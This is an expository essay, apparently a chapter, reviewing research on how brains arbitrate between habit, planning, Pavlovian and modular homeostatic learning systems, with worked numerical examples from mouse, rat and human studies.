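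The quantity in brackets is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a possible signal of this error in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went to a left or right port to collect a reward. In the lower striatum, dopamine release followed reward, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine release rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but responded little to reward and not at all to the sounds.

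Several results suggest that the signal does not simply accompany movement. It shrank as the mice learned which turn went with which sound, and changes in their speed and turning angle could not explain the decrease. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mice made the same turn. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not change it.

The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the turn that was paired with stimulation, but the stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial. Stimulation at the moment of the outcome had no effect. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received stimulation. The dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between a sound and a turn without making anything more attractive.

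A learner of this kind cannot learn the right response by itself. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a value-free controller on its own stayed at chance, because it began by turning left and right at random and then reinforced both. A value-based controller learned the task alone, and the two together learned it faster. The mice behaved much like the simulation. Eleven mice with lesions of the tail learned more slowly than ten controls and never reached the same level. In other mice, silencing the tail's output neurons made no significant difference early in training, and the effect of silencing began to grow consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The tail therefore seems able to run a trained response on its own, but it could not have learned the right one without help.

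Greenstreet and colleagues propose that action prediction errors train habits in general, but this goes beyond what they tested, and it is uncertain how far their findings extend to other habits. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their own animals. Two populations of neurons may account for the threat and movement responses. The lever-pressing habits of rats depend on a different region, the dorsolateral striatum. Movement-related dopamine is prominent there too, but Greenstreet and colleagues also recorded responses to reward in its rear part, next to the tail.

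### Working memory and repetition

People may learn from reward without a model-free controller even in the simple tasks that seem to suit one best. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. Participants saw a few pictures, one at a time and in mixed order, and had to learn which of three keys went with each. The computer told them whether each press was right. With only two pictures to learn, a participant can rely on *working memory*, which holds a small amount of information for a short time, such as a phone number while one dials it. Six pictures exceed its capacity, so any slower kind of learning has to contribute more.

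The players' mistakes reveal the slower process. Every picture has two wrong keys. If being told "wrong" lowers the stored value of a key, a player who errs again should tend to pick the other wrong key. Players did this when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, they no longer reliably avoided the wrong key they had already tried. In two datasets, most late mistakes with large sets were repeats.

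Models that combined working memory with stored values could not reproduce this, even when the stored values ignored wrong answers. Working memory still helps a little with six pictures, so it should steer players away from old mistakes. Something else had to be pulling them back to those mistakes. The model that fitted best had a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key after every press, right or wrong. Suppose a link has a strength of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a wrong press, a model-free value would fall to 0.36, while a link in this process would rise to 0.46.

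Alone, the slow process would entrench mistakes. But if working memory picks the right key often enough, repetition mostly strengthens right answers. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, the slow process alone performed at chance, however often the better option was rewarded. When working memory had half the weight, the slow process learned preferences like those of a model-free learner, which may explain why researchers mistook one for the other. With only two options, a player who avoids the wrong one repeats the right one, so we can't use the mistakes to distinguish the two accounts.

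Collins also checked whether the players had no use for stored values because the feedback was always accurate. In data from 34 people who played a version where the correct key brought good feedback on only 92% or 77% of presses, a model of this kind again fitted best. *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using artificial neural networks in place of hand-written learning rules. Its models predict people's choices well only if they have flexible memories of past events, because a running estimate of reward is not enough.

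Collins does not claim to have ruled out stored values. A model with all three processes could also produce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted worse. When experimenters test people well after learning, with no feedback and no help from working memory, their choices largely match the standard account's predictions. Other researchers still treat the slow process as ordinary reinforcement learning, as in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*. PsyPost's *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought* describes a study in which methylphenidate, a drug that raises dopamine levels, increased the learning rate of the slow process, whereas people's natural dopamine levels were associated with their reliance on working memory. This supports a division between a fast and a slow process. It is weaker evidence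 about what the slow process stores, because a higher learning rate would also speed up a value-free habit if most presses were right.

### The successor representation

There are also methods between planning and looking up a value. One of them, the *successor representation*, stores how often each state tends to follow from the present one, and keeps this apart from how good those states are. Write $M(s,s')$ for the number of future visits to state $s'$ that the learner expects from state $s$, with later visits discounted. The value of $s$ is then

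$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The learner can acquire $M$ from errors in predicting visits to states, much as a model-free learner acquires values from prediction errors. Using $M$ takes only one round of multiplying and adding, with no search through a tree.

In a hypothetical maze, the left-hand door opens onto a corridor that leads to a room with ten pellets, and the right-hand door onto a corridor that leads to a room with one. A rat with a successor representation has stored that the left-hand door leads to the first room. If the experimenter swaps the pellets and lets the rat see this, the rat will choose the right-hand door at once. If the experimenter instead swaps the far ends of the corridors, and shows the rat the change by putting it down inside each corridor, the rat will still choose the left-hand door. It has not gone through that door since the change, so its stored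 entry for the door is out of date. A model-based rat will choose correctly because it can combine the facts that the left-hand door leads to the left corridor and that the left corridor now leads to one pellet.

In two experiments, people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as expected if they rely partly on a successor representation. So a rat that passes the devaluation test by no longer pressing a lever for spoiled food must have some record of what the lever leads to, but it need not have searched through the consequences of pressing. Collins and Cockburn cite the successor representation as one of several ways a learner can appear to plan.

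### Pavlovian control

In all the methods so far, an animal can in principle learn to take any action in any state. Pavlovian control is more rigid. The animal learns which events predict good or bad outcomes, but its response is largely built in. It approaches things that signal food, and holds still or withdraws when it expects harm. Pigeons keep pecking a lit disc that signals grain even when every peck cancels the grain.

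In people, this appears as a bias. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* describes an experiment that varied the required action and the outcome independently. Some pictures required a button press and others required holding still, and in each case the right response either won money or avoided a loss. Holding still to win money was the difficult combination. A common model of the bias adds a fraction of the picture's overall value to the value of pressing. Suppose that holding still wins 80% of the time and pressing 20%, so that the picture is worth about 0.8 to a practised player. If the fraction is one half, the model adds 0.4 to the value of pressing, raising it from 0.2 to 0.6. With β at 2, as in the earlier example of the rat, the player holds still on 60% of trials instead of 77%.

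The brain scans from that experiment support the same conclusion. Activity in the striatum and the dopamine regions of the midbrain rose with the value of pressing and fell with the value of holding still, so these regions may encode reward partly as a readiness to act. A more ordinary explanation for the behaviour is that some players may have pressed early on, happened to win, and kept pressing without finding out that holding still was better.

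### Which divisions survive

The best recent support for the original pair comes from Ding and colleagues. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down behind the forehead, signals of model-based value appeared mainly in people who planned, but signals of model-free value appeared in everyone, including people whose choices showed no model-free influence. Ding and colleagues take this to suggest that model-free control is ubiquitous. Their finding is better evidence that a model-free system learns than that it controls behavior, since a signal that doesn't affect a person's choices isn't controlling them. The signal also may not be a stored value. In Collins's simulations, habit strengths came to resemble model-free values whenever another process steered choices well, and the two might be hard to distinguish in a brain scan.

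Even if the model-free controller turned out not to exist, there would be at least as many learning systems as before, though no single criterion picks them all out. The lesion experiments would still separate acting on the current worth of an outcome from acting regardless of it, because those results don't depend on what the second process stores. The effect of the number of pictures would still separate a fast, limited kind of learning from a slow one. Evidence from mice would still indicate that dopamine carries different errors in different parts of the striatum, and Pavlovian responses would still interfere with learned ones. Collins and Cockburn would rather stop counting systems and study the smaller operations that make up each one, such as identifying the state, evaluating the outcome and choosing the action.

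Value-free habits would change the nature of the conflict. When a model-free controller and a planner disagree, one of them is using outdated information. A value-free habit contains no estimate of reward that could be out of date. If the regular popcorn eaters had habits of this kind, those habits stored only what they usually did at the cinema and contained no overestimate of the stale popcorn's value.

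## How the brain decides which controller acts

When a rat no longer wants its food pellets, its stored response may favour pressing the lever while its planning favours not pressing it. *Arbitration* is the process that sets how much each controller influences the action. Theories of arbitration differ on what happens to the two recommendations.

In *winner takes all*, one controller supplies the value of an action and the other has no effect. In a *weighted mixture*, both contribute, as in the formula that Daw and colleagues fitted to the two-step task. If planning gives the lever a value of 0 and its stored value is still 1, winner takes all makes the lever worth either 0 or 1, while a mixture with 40% of the weight on planning makes it worth 0.6. The two rules are hard to tell apart over many choices, as in the two-step task.

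The controllers can also divide the work. A journalist may know from experience that getting interviews is a good goal for the morning, but have to plan how to reach a particular politician. Kool and colleagues describe experiments in which people seemed to choose goals by stored value and plan how to reach them. In another experiment they review, people planned part of the way through a three-step game and used stored values for the rest. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values throughout.

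Finally, one system can train the other. In Dyna, a 1990 design for learning programs, a planner simulates sequences of states and rewards, and a model-free learner updates its stored values as if those sequences had happened. The program can do this while idle, then look up the values when it has to act quickly.

Kool and colleagues report a test of this idea in people. Participants first learned that action A led to one state and action B to another. They then learned that A paid more than B. Next, they practised in the two states without making the opening choice, and learned that B's state paid more than A's. When they returned to the opening choice, the experimenters told them that only this choice would now earn money, so a planner should have ignored the later states. A model-free learner should have ignored them too, because it had never experienced the new rewards after making the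 opening choice. But the participants shifted towards B. A distracting task during the separate practice weakened the shift, and a short rest before the final test reduced the effect of the distraction. Distraction during the final test made no difference. The participants seem to have planned beforehand and then chosen by stored value.

Training makes the controllers disagree less often, but an animal still needs some way to settle the disagreements that remain.

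### Uncertainty

In the 2005 model by Daw and colleagues, the value of each action comes from whichever controller is more certain of it. Each controller has a probability distribution over the action's possible values, and the variance of this distribution measures its uncertainty. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds. If a rat knows that a lever gives a reward on exactly half of all presses, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, even though it can't predict the outcome of any one press.

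The two controllers start out equally uncertain, and both become more certain with experience. The model-based controller does so faster, because information about a reward spreads back through the model-free controller's stored values only one action at a time. So early in training, the model-based controller is more certain about both the lever and the magazine.

However, searching through consequences introduces its own errors, because a brain has to take shortcuts such as ignoring some branches of the tree. The model represents these errors as noise that builds up with every step of the search, no matter how much the rat has practised. Looking up a stored value adds almost no noise.

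Training never removes all the uncertainty. In the model, the task may change, so old observations gradually lose relevance and each controller has only limited useful data. This limit affects the stored values more because the controller that learns them uses data less efficiently.

Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose that after long training, the variance of the search is 0.005 plus 0.005 for each step to the reward, and the variance of a stored value is 0.012. Entering the magazine is one step from the reward, so the search has a variance of 0.010 and the brain uses the search. Pressing the lever is two steps away, which raises the variance of the search to 0.015, so the brain uses the stored value. If the experimenter now spoils the food, the rat will value entering the magazine at 0 but will still value pressing the lever at 1.

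Daw and colleagues mention that the brain could instead average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. If the weights are inversely proportional to the estimates' variances, the lever in this example is worth 0.56 after the food is spoiled, and the magazine 0.45. Under this rule, a habit would weaken a rat's response to devaluation without abolishing it.

In simulations, the winner-takes-all rule reproduced the different effects of long training on lever pressing and on visits to the magazine. It also kept the model-based controller controlling behavior when the simulated rats had two actions for two rewards. Daw and colleagues built the model to explain these results, so the simulations show that the rule could produce them but are weak evidence that rats use it.

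For some actions, devaluing a food changes a rat's behavior only if the rat has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the rat needs to find out that it no longer likes the food. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the model-based controller's estimate more certain, which helps it prevail over the stored value. Their model therefore predicts that rats with lesions that disable the stored values will respond to devaluation without first tasting the devalued food.

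One difficulty is that estimating the variance of the search requires running the search. A rat would have to plan before it could discover that its plan was less reliable than its habit, so the rule could improve its choices but would not save it any effort.

### Speed and accuracy

Planning also takes time. Rats learning a maze often pause at a fork and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing, but they do this less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, took this as a sign that planning is slow and habit is fast. In their model, an animal plans only if the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the reward it could otherwise earn in the time planning takes.

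Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.6 for the left path and 0.5 for the right, but the left path is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.8. Planning would change the rat's choice only if it revealed that the left path was worth 0.4. The rat would then go right and gain 0.1, so the expected gain from planning is 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the rat gets an average reward of 0.01 per second, it forgoes 0.02 of reward by planning, and planning is worthwhile. If the average reward is 0.04 per second, it would forgo 0.08, so it should go left without planning.

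With more training, the range of likely values narrows. Once the rat is sure that the left path is worth at least 0.55, nothing it could discover about that path would change its choice, so it has no reason to plan. But if the two paths are worth the same, even a little uncertainty means that planning could change its choice. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain why rats with two equally good actions remain sensitive to devaluation after long training.

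This rule estimates the gain from planning using only the stored values, so unlike the rule based on variance, it lets the animal decide whether to plan without planning first. It assumes that planning would reveal the true value. It cannot use information that has not yet affected the stored values. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that telling a person something new about the task may change how accurately they can plan, but will not change the estimated benefit of planning. The evidence for the model comes from simulations of earlier findings.

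### Reliability of predictions

Judging a controller by its recent mistakes takes less computation. *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) proposes that the brain does this for both controllers. A person's model of the task is unreliable if they keep arriving in unexpected states, and their stored values are unreliable if they keep receiving more or less reward than expected. The rule slightly favours model-free control, to allow for the effort of planning. It sets a single balance between the controllers at each moment, whereas the 2005 rule picks a controller separately for each action.

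Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, give the equation for the weight on planning, $P$:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \alpha\,(1 - P) - \beta P$$

Here α is the rate at which control moves towards planning, and it rises as the stored values become less reliable. The rate in the other direction, β, rises as the model of the task becomes less reliable. If both rates stay constant, $P$, the weight on planning, settles at α/(α + β), which is 75% when α is 0.3 and β is 0.1.

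Kim and colleagues used this framework to test whether people also respond to the complexity of a task. Twenty-four adults made two choices in a row to reach coloured tokens, whose value in cents changed every round. The second choice had either two options or four. The transitions were either predictable, with a 90% chance of the usual result, or random, with a 50% chance of either result.

Players planned more when there were four options, according to the best of the 117 model versions compared. The researchers had expected the extra options to overwhelm the players' planning and make them more model-free. Random transitions made players plan less, and when the task was both complex and random, they tended to fall back on model-free control.

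The weight on planning is estimated from a fitted model, and the interaction between complexity and randomness was only just significant in that estimate (p = 0.039). The interaction was much clearer in a separate measure of how closely the players' choices matched those of an ideal planner (p < 0.0001). But extra options also give a player less practice with each one, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the players may have planned more because their stored values had become worse, as the original reliability rule would predict.

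In brain scans from both studies, activity in the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of the two controllers. Lee and colleagues suggest that arbitration works by adjusting the influence of the model-free system. The scans are consistent with an arbitrator in this region, but the activity could also result from arbitration elsewhere.

Evidence from brain damage is more direct, though it concerns a different pair of learning systems. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalyses the choices of monkeys that could learn either which picture brought reward or which movement did. In the fitted model, damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, changed the initial balance between the two kinds of learning. This suggests that the amygdala may help an animal identify which kind of learning suits its environment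 and keep using it.

### Costs and benefits

People think harder when more money is at stake. Neither accuracy nor reliability explains this, since multiplying a reward does not make either controller's predictions more accurate. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) proposed that the brain compares how much reward each controller earns in a particular task, after subtracting a penalty for planning.

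There is good evidence that planning uses a limited resource, so a person who plans one choice has less capacity to think about other things. Kool and colleagues review a version of the two-step task in which people sometimes had to hold two numbers in mind as they played. On those rounds, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. In another experiment, magnetic pulses that disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex made people's choices more model-free.

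To test the proposal, the researchers needed a game in which planning earns more points, which it doesn't in the original two-step task. Their game had two opening screens, each showing a different pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to the first of two planets and the other ship to the second. The points available on each planet drifted over time. A planner who finds that a planet now gives more points can choose the right ship on either screen, while a model-free learner has to learn about each ship separately. People who planned more in this game earned more points (a correlation of 0.55). In the original task, the correlation was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance.

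On some rounds, a signal told players that the rewards were worth five times as much as usual. In the new game, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 on ordinary rounds to 0.87 on these high-stakes rounds (p = 0.002). In the original task, where planning brings no advantage, it went from 0.17 to 0.31, and the overall effect was not significant (p = 0.63). These results don't fit the idea that people plan more whenever the stakes are high. Players of the original task had noticed the signal, because they chose their preferred option more consistently on high-stakes rounds.

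These results support the idea that the brain compares costs and benefits, though not decisively. The difference between the two games was significant (p = 0.014), but a non-significant result in the original task does not show that stakes had no effect there. People also differ in how much they adjust their planning to the situation, and it isn't clear why. In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022) found that one candidate, a personality trait that reflects how much people enjoy effortful thinking, did not explain the differences.

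### Learning how much to plan

A brain that weighs the effort of planning against its benefits has to learn how useful planning is in each environment. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn this without being told. They gave 140 students a version of the spaceship game. For the first 125 rounds, the opening screen repeated on 80% of rounds for half of the students and usually alternated for the other half. Planning is more useful when the screens alternate, because players then need to apply what they learned on one screen to the other.

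Both groups then played 125 more rounds in which the screen was equally likely to repeat or change. The students trained on alternating screens had an average planning weight of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others (p < 0.01, one-sided test). Since both groups were now playing the same game, the difference must have come from earlier experience or chance.

The effect was modest and did not appear in every analysis. When Held and colleagues directly compared how often students returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The students trained on repeating screens were also more likely to choose the same spaceship again regardless of reward. They may have learned that planning was less useful, or they may have become more inclined to repeat their choices.

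The second possibility would not require a separate arbitrator. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a model in which a person's first choices in a new situation depend mainly on expected reward. Each time they take an action there, a counter for that action goes up by one, making them more likely to repeat it. As the counts grow, the person relies less on planning, as if they had decided it was no longer worth the effort. This explanation would also suit value-free habits, which have a strength but no value estimate, and so no variance to compare.

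However, repetition alone probably does not determine how strongly a habit influences behaviour. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people practised a sequence of actions and then had 600 milliseconds to make each response. The habit's influence grew with repetition, as a model that counts repetitions would predict. But the study's modelling suggested that at least half of the participants also adjusted that influence according to whether the habit agreed with their current goal.

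### Does the arbitrator need an arbitrator?

If the brain needs an arbitrator to choose between planning and habit, the arbitrator must have its own way of choosing, which might require another arbitrator, and so on without end. This is a special case of a general objection to explaining a mind by a smaller mind inside it. The objection also has a practical version. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) point out in *Deciding How To Decide* that arbitration is supposed to save effort, so it would be self-defeating if the brain had to think hard about whether to think hard.

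The usual reply is that comparing two numbers requires neither a goal nor a further choice. A pair of scales, for example, tips towards the heavier side without either. In the earlier example, the search had a variance of 0.010 at the magazine and the stored value had a variance of 0.012. A circuit that always passes on the value with the smaller variance would pass on the search's value, and no other part of the brain would have to decide whether to accept it. Such a circuit is not an agent under the working definition, because it does not select anything for the sake of an expected outcome.

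This answers the objection as long as the brain can get the numbers with little computation. Boureau and colleagues suggest that it relies on rough substitutes. The average reward rate can stand in for the reward lost by spending time, since there is more to miss in a richer environment. To estimate the benefit of planning, the brain could use *controllability*, meaning how much better the best action is than a typical one. Choosing carefully helps little when all actions yield similar rewards. These substitutes will sometimes mislead. For example, a rule based on current rewards may reject an effort that would be rewarded only much later, such as training an employee.

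*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* treats the regress as a problem about rational choice, in which each decision about how to decide requires another decision. A circuit can end the regress by simply acting, but this does not make its choice of controller a good one. For the circuit to choose well, evolution or experience must have given it a suitable rule.

The reply is least complete when the arbitrator itself has to learn, as it apparently did in the experiment by Held and colleagues. Outside such games, people can also learn which decision method to trust. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports such an effect in moral decisions.

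Kool and colleagues propose that the brain learns a "controller value" for planning and another for habit, using the same simple method as a model-free controller. Suppose the controller value of planning is 5. The person plans and earns 7 points, but the mental effort subtracts the equivalent of 1 point. The prediction error is 7 − 1 − 5 = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to 5.5. A person could learn when to plan through repeated updates like this, without an intelligent supervisor.

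But an arbitrator that learns begins to resemble the controllers it regulates. It stores values, learns from reward and chooses between options, although these options are ways of deciding rather than movements. It must sometimes try the controller that currently looks worse, or it would never discover that planning had become worthwhile. Something must also set how often it experiments, which situations it treats as alike, and how it weighs mental effort against reward. If another learner set each of these, the regress would return. The brain's development probably fixes at least some of them, which would end the regress, but the experiments do not show which ones.

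Even so, a model-free arbitrator would not be an agent under the working definition, because it would store how well planning had worked without representing what planning leads to. An arbitrator that predicted the consequences of using each controller, and chose between them to achieve some goal, would much more plausibly be an agent.

Certainty can settle a disagreement between two controllers only if both estimate the same thing, as they do in the model by Daw and colleagues. If one estimated food and the other safety, the animal could not decide which to follow by comparing how certain they were.

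## Subsystems with different goals

A hungry and thirsty animal may have food to its left and water to its right. Even if it knows exactly what it would find in each direction, it needs some way to weigh food against water. The brain could do this early, by turning all the animal's needs into a single reward for one learner. It would have parts with different goals only if it instead did this late, by giving each need its own learner and combining the learners' values when the animal has to act.

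### One reward for several needs

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the early version. Each bodily variable, such as water or temperature, has a *set point*, the level that is best for the body. The *drive* measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, use the form

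$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the present level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point.

An animal that is 2 units short of food and 3 units short of water has a drive of √(2⁴ + 3⁴) = 9.85. One unit of food lowers this to 9.06, a reward of 0.79. One unit of water lowers it to 5.66, a reward of 4.19. If the animal were not thirsty, the same unit of food would lower the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. Thirst therefore makes food less rewarding, even though the animal has only one learner and one goal.

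According to Yoshida and colleagues, animals show this kind of competition between needs, and models of this type reproduce it. So when a hungry animal ignores food until it has drunk, its behavior is not evidence that separate subsystems in its brain pursue food and water.

### Three ways to combine the same values

In the late version, a great deal depends on how the brain combines the values. Suppose a food module and a water module have learned these values for three actions:

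| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go right | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The same modules can produce different behavior depending on how the brain combines their values. If it adds the values, the animal goes right. If it follows the strongest single value, the animal goes left, because the food module assigns that move a 3. The brain could also use a mutual veto, under which the animal moves only if neither value would fall below what staying offers. The animal then stays, because going left would cut the water value from 1 to 0 and going right would cut the food value from 2 to 1.

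Adding the modules' values only makes sense if the two modules use comparable units. If every water value were half as large, the sums would be 3 for left, 2.25 for right and 2.5 for staying, and the animal would go left. Following the strongest value has the same weakness. Neither module can learn the right scale from its own rewards, because an animal can't work out how much water food is worth from food rewards alone. In a real animal, natural selection presumably sets the scale, at least roughly. The veto rule needs no common scale, because it compares values only within each module, but it often leaves the animal doing nothing.

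Adding up the pull of every goal can also lead to inaction. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a blog post, describes a simulated agent that moves around among several goals. When the agent followed the combined pull of its goals, it got stuck at a spot where no small move improved the total. The main simulations therefore let the strongest goal win, but when a powerful new goal appeared, the agent neglected three others that it had been tending regularly. The post leaves open which rule human and animal brains use.

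An agent that adds its modules' values need not get stuck if those values account for effects far enough in the future. Standing halfway between food and water makes the agent hungrier and thirstier, and values that reflected this would favour moving. However, learning such values is harder for a module that shares control of the body.

### Learning under shared control

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) analyses a program made of several learners, each with its own reward. Every learner sends its value for each possible action to a central arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars call the learners subagents, but learners that store only values are not agents under the working definition.

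If modules send values instead of recommending actions, the arbitrator can find a compromise. Suppose staying were worth 2.9 to the food module and 2.4 to the water module in the table above. The food module would still recommend left and the water module right, so an arbitrator that received only recommendations would lack the information that staying was nearly as good for each module as its preferred action.

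The difficulty concerns what each learner assumes about later choices. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the learner updates the value of an action using the highest-valued action in the next state:

$$\text{target} = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Here $r_i$ and $Q_i$ are the reward and stored values of learner $i$. This works for a learner that controls every action, because it will take the action it values most, but a module that shares control may not be able to take that action.

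For example, an animal can go to a clearing with 6 units of food and 6 of water, or to a fork where it must choose between a path to 10 units of food and a path to 9 units of water. The food module values the fork at 10, as if the animal will take the food path, and the water module values it at 9, as if the animal will take the water path. These values add up to 19, compared with 12 for the clearing, so the animal goes to the fork and gets only 10 units. It will keep making this mistake however often it visits the fork, because each module's value would be correct if that module alone controlled the animal.

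SARSA, described in the section on model-free control, fixes this by replacing the maximum with the value of the action the animal actually takes next. If the arbitrator chooses the food path at the fork, the food module learns that the fork is worth 10 and the water module learns that it is worth 0. The sum is now 10, and the animal correctly prefers the clearing. The modules' values can be added safely because they are all based on the same future behaviour. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole program reaches the best policy for the total reward when its modules use SARSA, but a worse one when they use Q-learning.

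"Best" here means best for the sum of the rewards. The remedy corrects each module's predictions of what the animal will do, but it doesn't correct the scale on which the arbitrator compares food with water.

### One network against four modules

Dulberg and colleagues compared the early and late versions in a simulated grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, which began at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Moving onto a square raised each level by the amount of the matching resource there, and every level fell by 0.004 per step. The resources never ran out, so the agent could satisfy one need indefinitely by staying near one resource, but its other levels would keep falling. The agent could see only its own levels and a block of nine squares around it, and it had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

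One design was a single neural network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, each learning from the drive for one need, and chose a move by adding their values. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. All four smaller networks received the same input as the single network, so they differed from one another only in their rewards.

Programmers usually make a learner act at random for a while, so that it tries actions it does not yet value. Dulberg and colleagues varied how many steps it took for random moves to fall to 1% of the total, from 1 to 10,000. The single network did better with longer exploration, while the modules did well at every length. With almost no random moves, the modules matched or beat the best versions of the single network. The proposed explanation is that each module's influence on the agent's moves provides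 exploration for the others. When the water module's values take the agent towards water, the food module learns about squares that its own values would have led the agent to avoid.

From step 15,000 on, the researchers held the fourth level at 20, far higher than either design had encountered. Across 50 runs of each design, the modules kept the other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

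The reward formula may contribute as much to this difference as the number of learners does. With one level stuck 15 units from its set point, the combined drive can't fall below √(15⁴) = 225. Ending a shortage of 1 unit in another need lowers the drive by only about 0.002, compared with 1 if every other need were satisfied. The module for that need still receives a reward of 1. A single network could avoid this shrinking of the reward if its reward were the sum of the four modules' rewards, though the unfamiliar input might still disrupt its behavior. The 2022 comparison did not include such a network.

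The modules did well even though they used Q-learning, which should have made them too optimistic in the way Russell and Zimdars describe. A short horizon may have limited the damage. Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.5 because the single network performed best with that value. A reward ten steps away therefore counted for about a thousandth of its full amount.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a 2023 follow-up by the same researchers, again found advantages for the modules, this time in a variety of environments, including some that changed. It attributes these advantages to the built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the task. The earlier paper suggests that modular learning could eventually give a mathematical account of the inner conflicts that psychodynamic theories describe. So far, the simulations give a reason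 why a brain might benefit from separate learners for separate needs, but they are not evidence that any brain has them.

### Conflict in a system with one purpose

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, proved mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making structure can contain "selfish" agents in conflict, even if the whole has a single purpose. Natural selection therefore need not rule out brains whose parts work against one another, even though they look wasteful compared with brains that make decisions seamlessly.

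A made-up case, much simpler than theirs, shows how a limit can have this effect. A bush has berries worth 2 or 6, and the danger of approaching it subtracts 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. The animal should approach unless the berries are worth 2 and the danger subtracts 5. If it always chooses correctly, it gains an average of 1.75 per bush.

Suppose, however, that no part of the animal's brain can receive more than one signal. A part that receives only the berry signal does best by approaching when the berries are worth 6, which gains 1.5 on average. A part that receives only the danger signal can also gain at most 1.5. But if one part pushes the animal forward in proportion to the berries, the other pushes it back in proportion to the danger, and the body follows the stronger push, the animal chooses correctly every time and gains the full 1.75. The two parts oppose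 each other at every bush, but the animal would do worse if it lost either one.

The conflict in this example depends on the limit on signals. A part that received both signals could subtract the danger from the value of the berries itself, and no conflict would arise. Livnat and Pippenger's theorem also depends on physiological limits. They conclude that conflict can emerge even when natural selection acts only on the whole animal, so it does not require parts that reproduce separately or compete to survive.

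The theorem shows that an optimal system can contain conflict, but not that optimal systems usually do, or that real brains have the kind of limits that produce it. It also does not imply that a given conflict is good for the person who has it, since a brain can contain both useful and harmful conflicts. And a component in a model can behave selfishly without representing a goal, as the two parts in the berry example do.

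Bisin and Iantchev's *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (2010) gives a different evolutionary argument, based on harmful mutations. In its modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own built-in response. In its unitary design, all three modules connect directly, so a mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. If the modules have 2, 1 and 1 harmful mutations, all 4 affect the unitary animal, but at most 2 affect the modular one. In a stable environment, a modular population therefore grows faster in the long run. Many of its members have advisory modules that disagree, but this hardly ever affects their behaviour.

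If the environment changes in ways the animals can't detect, the disagreement can be useful. It makes different animals behave differently, so a change is less likely to harm all of them. But in such environments, the modular design is guaranteed to do better only if it can distinguish situations precisely enough.

Much of this result follows from the assumption that every mutation in a unitary brain affects behaviour, but a real unitary brain might have backup circuits. The advisory modules' responses conflict because mutations have changed them, so the modules need not have different rewards, unlike in the conflict between food and water.

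### Committees with vetoes

Under the veto rule, the animal between food and water stays put. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that such a system could be rational, even though it looks indecisive. Economists usually describe a rational agent by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Various theorems support this description by showing that a system without a utility function wastes resources or lets others exploit it. For example, if people would pay to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, anchovy for pepperoni and pepperoni for mushroom, a trader could charge them three times and return them to the pizza they started with.

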